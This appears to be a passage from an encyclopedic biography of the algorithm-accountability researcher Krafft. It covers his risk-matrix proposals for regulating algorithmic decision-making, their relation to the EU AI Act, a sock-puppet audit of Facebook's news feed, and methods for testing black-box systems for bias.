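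They also reject an "Algorithmen-TÜV", named after the organisations that inspect German cars. Unlike a car, an ADM system cannot be approved in isolation, because its risk depends on where it is used. They do support an agency that would enforce the transparency duties and carry out some of the checks.

A risk class indicates how closely to examine a system, but not whether the system is any good. In their white paper *Kritikalität von KI-Systemen in ihren jeweiligen Anwendungskontexten*, Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel call the related idea of criticality a necessary but not sufficient building block of trustworthiness.

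### The journal version

Pascal König, of the social sciences department in Kaiserslautern, joined Krafft and Zweig as a third author and brought the political science side of the argument. Their joint article, *How to regulate algorithmic decision-making*, keeps the risk matrix and adds a theory of why control is difficult. *Regulation & Governance* accepted it in October 2020 and included it in a 2022 issue.

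Krafft and colleagues draw on the principal-agent model, in which one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, who may pursue its own interests. Scholars had usually treated an organisation as the principal, such as a parliament overseeing a bureaucracy. Krafft and colleagues start instead with the people a system scores, who need ways to hold it to account. The article sorts the technical instruments for this by the kind of accountability they provide.

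The article also explains why the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, is not enough. Its rule on automated decisions covers only those made "solely" by machine, so a company might escape it by adding a token human step. The GDPR's duties to inform are vague. Even a clear right to an explanation would help only in some cases, because a rejected applicant who learns the reason still cannot tell whether the developers took care to avoid bias.

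### Reception in Berlin

In January 2019 Zweig spoke on black-box methods to her colleagues on the Bundestag's inquiry commission on artificial intelligence. In her slides on the subject, *Black-Box-Analyse-Methoden*, she placed uses such as credit scoring, the rejection of job applicants, the identification of terrorists and autonomous weapons on the risk matrix. She added that personalising a service always moves it to the right, towards greater harm.

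She also said that inspectors need unlimited and anonymous access for black-box tests, so that the provider cannot recognise their queries. This condition matters for class 1. A company that could recognise the queries might treat inspectors better than customers, and a special test interface would make this easy. Neither the talk nor the slides show that the commission adopted the matrix.

The link to the Data Ethics Commission, which advised the federal government, is weaker. In its response, *Stellungnahme zum Gutachten und den Empfehlungen der Datenethikkommission* (2020), the digital industry association Bitkom dates the commission's opinion to 23 October 2019 and counts 75 recommendations. One of them was to regulate algorithmic systems according to risk. Wendehorst (2024), in *Datenethikkommission revisited*, describes a "criticality pyramid" in which a system's potential for harm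 determines its level. A list of criteria makes it possible to check a system's placement, and a large "green area" covers harmless systems.

The resemblance is plain, and the vzbv report had appeared nine months earlier, which makes influence possible but does not prove it. The idea of graded rules was also older than the report. Krafft and Zweig mention that vzbv had already asked for measures in proportion to the risk in 2017, and the journal article cites a 2015 study by Saurwein and colleagues which argued against a one-size-fits-all approach. The consumer federation followed the commission's work closely. Its *Evaluierung* (2020) examined how far the German government and the European Commission had carried out the recommendations, which shows its interest in them but not where they came from.

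### The risk categories of the EU AI Act

The EU later made risk the basis of a general law. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the European Commission's 2021 proposal distinguished unacceptable, high and limited risks. Krafft and Zweig had also wanted one general framework instead of parallel rules in consumer, employment and tax law. This similarity, too, does not prove that they influenced the EU law.

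The Act classifies most high-risk systems by their use. Its Annex III lists eight areas, including employment, and expressly includes targeted job adverts. A job website therefore falls under the high-risk rules however many competitors it has, whereas the matrix takes competition into account. The Act and the matrix are closer at the top of the scale, since the Act bans certain forms of social scoring. Krafft and Zweig specify what outsiders must be able to learn and check, while the Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks and data internally and to enable human oversight.

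Most of these duties do not yet apply. The EU published the Act in July 2024 and amended it in 2026. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the amendment postponed the duties for systems in Annex III by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The duties for other high-risk systems start in August 2028. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI has applied since 2 August 2026.

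The delay has not satisfied critics who consider the Act too strict. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment has only postponed the problem. Krafft and Zweig had hoped to avoid overregulation by reserving the heaviest duties for few systems. But their method requires a separate judgement about each use, and a company can check a list of uses more easily than it can predict the outcome of a workshop.

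## The doctorate, methods of testing for bias, and Trusted AI, 2020–2026

Under the risk classes, operators of all but the most harmless systems would have to let inspectors test those systems. Facebook offered Krafft no such access, and the vzbv report had called a study of its news feed almost impossible. *Why do we need to be bots* (2020), by Krafft, Marc Hauer and Zweig, describes an attempt at such a study. Hauer, a colleague in Zweig's group, became Krafft's most regular collaborator on testing methods.

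### Thirty fake accounts

Followers of Rhein-Neckar Fernsehen, a regional television channel, complained that its Facebook page seemed to show them only crime news, although the channel also posted weather forecasts and municipal news. Krafft and colleagues wanted to know whether followers saw only some of the channel's posts. They also suspected a feedback loop in which a few clicks on crime stories led Facebook to show more crime stories and less of everything else.

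The channel gave the team full access to its Facebook account, but the account's statistics did not show which posts had reached which followers. Facebook did not answer a request for extended research access. The team also ruled out a data donation, because volunteers would have had to share their whole feed, including private content.

The team therefore set up 30 fake accounts by hand, each following only the channel. Every day a program logged in to each account, scrolled through the feed like a human user and saved the posts. After the first day Facebook was choosing different posts for seemingly identical accounts, and after three days no two accounts had the same selection. From the fourth day Facebook banned several accounts a day because the team could not give a telephone number to verify them. After ten days none were left.

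The study answered neither of its questions, but the early divergence it found would complicate any new attempt. If accounts with the same history receive different feeds, a difference between two real followers' feeds may have nothing to do with what they clicked on. Researchers would first have to measure how far the feeds of identical accounts diverge, which requires many accounts that last longer than ten days. Krafft and colleagues considered inventing telephone numbers or hiring people to run the accounts, but thought this was far too much effort for such a simple question.

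### The five-step model

The same paper divides a black-box analysis into five steps and treats each as a place where errors can occur:

1. **Access.** The researchers choose how to put queries to the system. In a "scraping audit" a program sends them openly as a program. In a "sock puppet audit" it imitates a person, as on Facebook. In a "crowdsourced audit" real users send the queries or let a program send them from their accounts, as in #Datenspende. The three terms come from a 2014 paper by Sandvig and colleagues.
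2. **Data collection.** The answers go to a central store.
3. **Cleaning.** The researchers remove faulty or unusable records.
4. **Analysis.** They apply statistical or other tests to the cleaned data.
5. **Communication.** They present the results.

Mistakes in an early step limit all the later ones, as the fault in the first Firefox plug-in did in #Datenspende.

Steps two to five would fit almost any empirical study. The first is peculiar to black-box analysis, because the owner of the system can stop the research there, and the paper concentrates on it. It makes four demands on lawmakers:

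- Platforms should provide an interface that tells page owners more about who sees their posts, with wider access for accredited researchers.
- Accredited scientists should be allowed to run automated accounts, provided that these do not manipulate other users.
- Users should be able to share selected parts of their feed, if possible anonymously.
- Neither terms of use nor other rules should criminalise research without criminal intent.

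Krafft and colleagues share Zweig's concern that a platform could recognise its inspectors and behave differently for them, as the cars in the Dieselgate affair did on the test stand. This risk weakens the first two demands most, since accredited accounts are the easiest to recognise. Selective sharing is more robust because the data come from real users. They also warn that a state able to look into every black box could use this power for surveillance, so they want the state to enable others to do the checking.

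### From research method to guide for outsiders

In *Crucial Challenges in Large-Scale Black Box Analyses* (2021), Krafft, Reber and colleagues sort the difficulties of larger studies by the form of access, drawing partly on the work with stem cell adverts. They describe their own studies as one-off and exploratory, and end with open questions about permanent ones.

RPTU accepted Krafft's dissertation, with Zweig as his advisor, on 9 October 2024 and published the 234-page text online that November. Krafft wrote *Black-Box Analysis of Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems* (Krafft, 2024) for patient and consumer advocates, charities, regulators, and researchers in the social and biomedical sciences. They may be the first to suspect that a system does harm, but they usually lack the technical knowledge to investigate it. Krafft offers them a process model that builds on traditional black-box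 analysis and that they can adapt to their own field. He developed and tested the model in several studies from different disciplines. The questions it can help answer depend on the access investigators can get.

The stem cell study had already brought an outside expert together with computer scientists. A model showing both sides which decisions come first could have helped them choose what to store. But computer scientists did the technical work in that study, as they did in #Datenspende and the Facebook study. The three studies are therefore evidence that experts from other fields can help run a black-box analysis, but they provide little evidence about whether those experts could run one alone.

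The dissertation discusses social, technical and legal limits. Krafft's earlier studies provide examples of each: too few patients volunteered, Facebook banned the fake accounts, and terms of use often forbid automated downloads. Krafft accepts that black-box analysis alone cannot overcome all these limits.

The method cannot establish intention. Krafft suggests that his model could help determine whether Google's search results are intended to manipulate people politically. An outsider can establish that results favour one party, but the same pattern could come from a deliberate choice, a side effect of the ranking or the behaviour of other users. The 2020 paper stated more carefully that a black-box analysis can reveal unwanted behaviour whether or not anyone intended it.

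Krafft's political demands include suitable interfaces for investigators and legal certainty for black-box analyses, both of which had already appeared in 2020. He also wants stronger rights for the people whose data the systems process, and continuous monitoring by a watchdog. Such monitoring would have supplied the data from before Google's ban that the stem cell study lacked. Regulators can also use the model to see how much an external analysis costs when the platform does not cooperate.

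### What counts as bias

The process model specifies when to analyse the data but leaves the choice of test to the investigator. Krafft, Hauer and Zweig addressed this choice in a May 2024 article that collects methods of testing black boxes for bias. Hauer finished his doctorate under Zweig that December. In *Accountability of AI-based Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems*, Hauer (2024) goes through the stages of software development to find where others can inspect the work, and examines audits, certificates and fairness tests.

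The joint article defines bias as a deviation from a statistical standard. Some bias is intended, as when recruitment software favours applicants with better references. Bias becomes discrimination when it concerns a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex that the law forbids using as a basis for unequal treatment in the given context.

Deleting the protected attribute from the data does not solve the problem, because other features can correlate with it. A French university admissions system considered where applicants lived. Only fairly wealthy people could afford to live near many of the renowned universities, so an applicant's postcode partly reflected family wealth. Testers must therefore know the attribute they are worried about, even if the system does not use it.

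What they can find out also depends on how much of the system they can observe. The article distinguishes four kinds of black box:

- Only the outputs are visible. A strange result may then come from a strange input that the tester cannot see.
- The tester can see and change some inputs, while others stay hidden, such as a user's past behaviour.
- All inputs and their outputs are visible.
- The system is open in principle but too complex for people to understand.

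The article concentrates on systems whose inputs and outputs are all visible. A credit-scoring service would qualify if testers could fill in its entire form and see the score. Google and Facebook, which Krafft had studied, have hidden inputs, so the same tests give less certain results on them.

### Tests with and without an oracle

A test oracle is a source that provides the correct output for a given input. For the COMPAS predictions, the oracle was the later record of who had reoffended. Many decisions about people have no oracle. In hiring, for example, nobody can say for certain which applicant was the right one. The article therefore sorts tests by whether they need an oracle.

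| Test | What the tester compares | Oracle needed? | Can an intermediary run it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | Acceptance rates of suitable people in each group, and of unsuitable people in each group | Yes | Yes |
| Counterfactual fairness | A person's result with that of an altered copy, for example with the sex changed | Yes, according to the article | Yes, in at least two rounds |
| Independence | Acceptance rates of all people in each group | No | Yes |
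| Differential testing | The results of two similar systems for the same inputs | No; the second system stands in for one | Yes |
| Metamorphic testing | The results with a rule about how they should change | No | Yes |
| Adversarial testing | Results for many altered inputs, in search of a person whose result changes with the protected attribute | No | No |

Suppose a company uses software to select job applicants, and the tester knows who is suitable. Groups A and B each have 100 suitable applicants. The software accepts 80 of those in group A and 60 of those in group B, so the acceptance rates are 0.80 and 0.60, a gap of 0.20. If the tester allows a gap of at most 0.10, the software fails.

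Separation also requires equal acceptance rates among unsuitable applicants. Suppose each group has 100 unsuitable applicants, and the software accepts 10 from group A and 30 from group B. This gap is also 0.20, so the software fails again. Overall, however, it has accepted 90 of 200 people from each group. A tester without an oracle, who can only compare the overall rates, would find no difference and pass the software on independence, even though it rejects twice as many suitable people from group B as from group A.

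An oracle can also be wrong. If "suitable" means that a manager once rated the person highly, and managers underrated group B, the test treats their prejudiced ratings as correct. According to the article, such a test can miss any bias that the system shares with its oracle.

The threshold of 0.10 is also open to dispute, since the same software would pass with a threshold of 0.25. Whoever designs the test has to choose the threshold, and according to the article, in most cases neither laws nor technical standards give a figure or a method for choosing one. A company that tests its own product could choose a lenient threshold, so the threshold should be published and fixed before the test begins.

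The number of people tested also matters. If the 100 suitable applicants in each group are a random sample, chance could easily shift the measured gap by 0.12 in either direction. The true gap probably lies between about 0.08 and 0.32, which is good evidence that the software treats the groups differently but does not show whether the true gap exceeds 0.10. According to the article, there must be enough test data to give statistically significant results, and deciding how much is enough is a separate challenge.

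### Comparing individual cases

Other tests change an input and check how the output changes. In the simplest counterfactual test, the tester copies an applicant's data, changes only the sex and checks whether the result stays the same. But the copy may be unrealistic. If the data include shoe size, a woman whose recorded sex is changed to male keeps a woman's shoe size. In a more demanding version, the tester first draws a causal graph, a diagram of which features influence which others, and then also adjusts all the features that depend on sex. Drawing the graph requires expert knowledge and subjective decisions.

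The article classifies this test as one that needs an oracle, which is hard to understand because the tester compares two outputs with each other and does not need to know which is correct. The test does need a good causal graph.

In metamorphic testing, the tester first writes down a rule. For instance, if two applicants differ only in sex and years of experience, the more experienced one should score at least as high. The tester then looks for pairs that break the rule. Differential testing sends the same applicants to a second system, perhaps an older version or a competitor's product, and examines the cases where the two disagree. It misses any bias that the two systems share, and according to the article, different developers tend to make the same mistakes.

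No tester can try every possible applicant. Three features with three possible values each already give 27 combinations. Pairwise testing reduces these to nine, chosen so that every pair of values from two different features occurs once. But the nine tests may miss a bias that appears only when three particular values occur together. The article therefore concludes that its methods can prove bias but never rule it out.

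### Leaving the test to an intermediary

An operator may refuse to let outsiders query its system but agree to have someone on its own side, whom the article calls a mediator, run the queries for them. The tester gives the mediator a list of inputs and gets the outputs back. This arrangement protects business secrets and saves the operator the cost of a secure interface. The method works for any test whose inputs the tester can write down beforehand. The full counterfactual test takes at least two rounds, because the tester uses the first results to work out how strongly the features depend on one another.

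Adversarial testing is the exception. The tester's program needs direct access because each new query depends on the previous answer and a search can take hundreds or thousands of queries.

In this arrangement, the tester can hardly check whether the intermediary ran the queries properly and returned the true results. In the job applicant example, an intermediary who changed 15 rejections in group B to acceptances would reduce the gap among suitable applicants from 0.20 to 0.05. According to the article, a test is therefore more credible if an independent body both designs it and carries it out.

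Testers still have to make some choices that the article doesn't settle. The authors write that they could also have used sock puppets for #Datenspende, but they chose real users, who selected themselves. The authors want researchers to document and justify every such decision if the results are to support a legal or social claim.

### Trusted AI

Zweig's group now lists Krafft as a former member. His later work is connected with Trusted AI GmbH, a limited company in Otterbach, near Kaiserslautern. Implisense, a company directory, describes it as a very small IT firm and gives its number in the Kaiserslautern commercial register as HRB 32678. Implisense lists the firm's products and services as algorithms, workshops and development, but it takes these terms from public mentions of the firm and does not guarantee their accuracy.

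Implisense gives no date of incorporation. It lists two contacts, their names masked except for the initials T. K. and W. Z., but not their roles, so they could be founders, managers or employees. The initials T. K. match Krafft's.

Two flyers published by the consultancy CPC AG in December 2023 list Krafft, with a Trusted AI e-mail address, beside two CPC contacts. *Ganzheitliches Entwickeln von KI Use Cases* (2023) offers companies help in planning how to put their most promising uses of AI into practice, including how to inform, involve and train the people concerned. *KI Projekt Check Up* (2023) is for companies that already have an AI project. CPC promises to identify risks early, solve existing problems and embed the project in the organisation.

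Like Krafft's research, the check-up looks for faults in a system. It is more accurately described as consulting than as an audit, because an audit is an independent check against stated criteria and the check-up includes improving the project it examines. Neither CPC nor Implisense calls Trusted AI an auditor. The consultant's position is also the reverse of Krafft's when he studied Facebook, because a company that orders a check-up has a reason to open its system.

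The flyers name no clients and give Krafft no job title. They are the latest dated evidence of his role at the firm.
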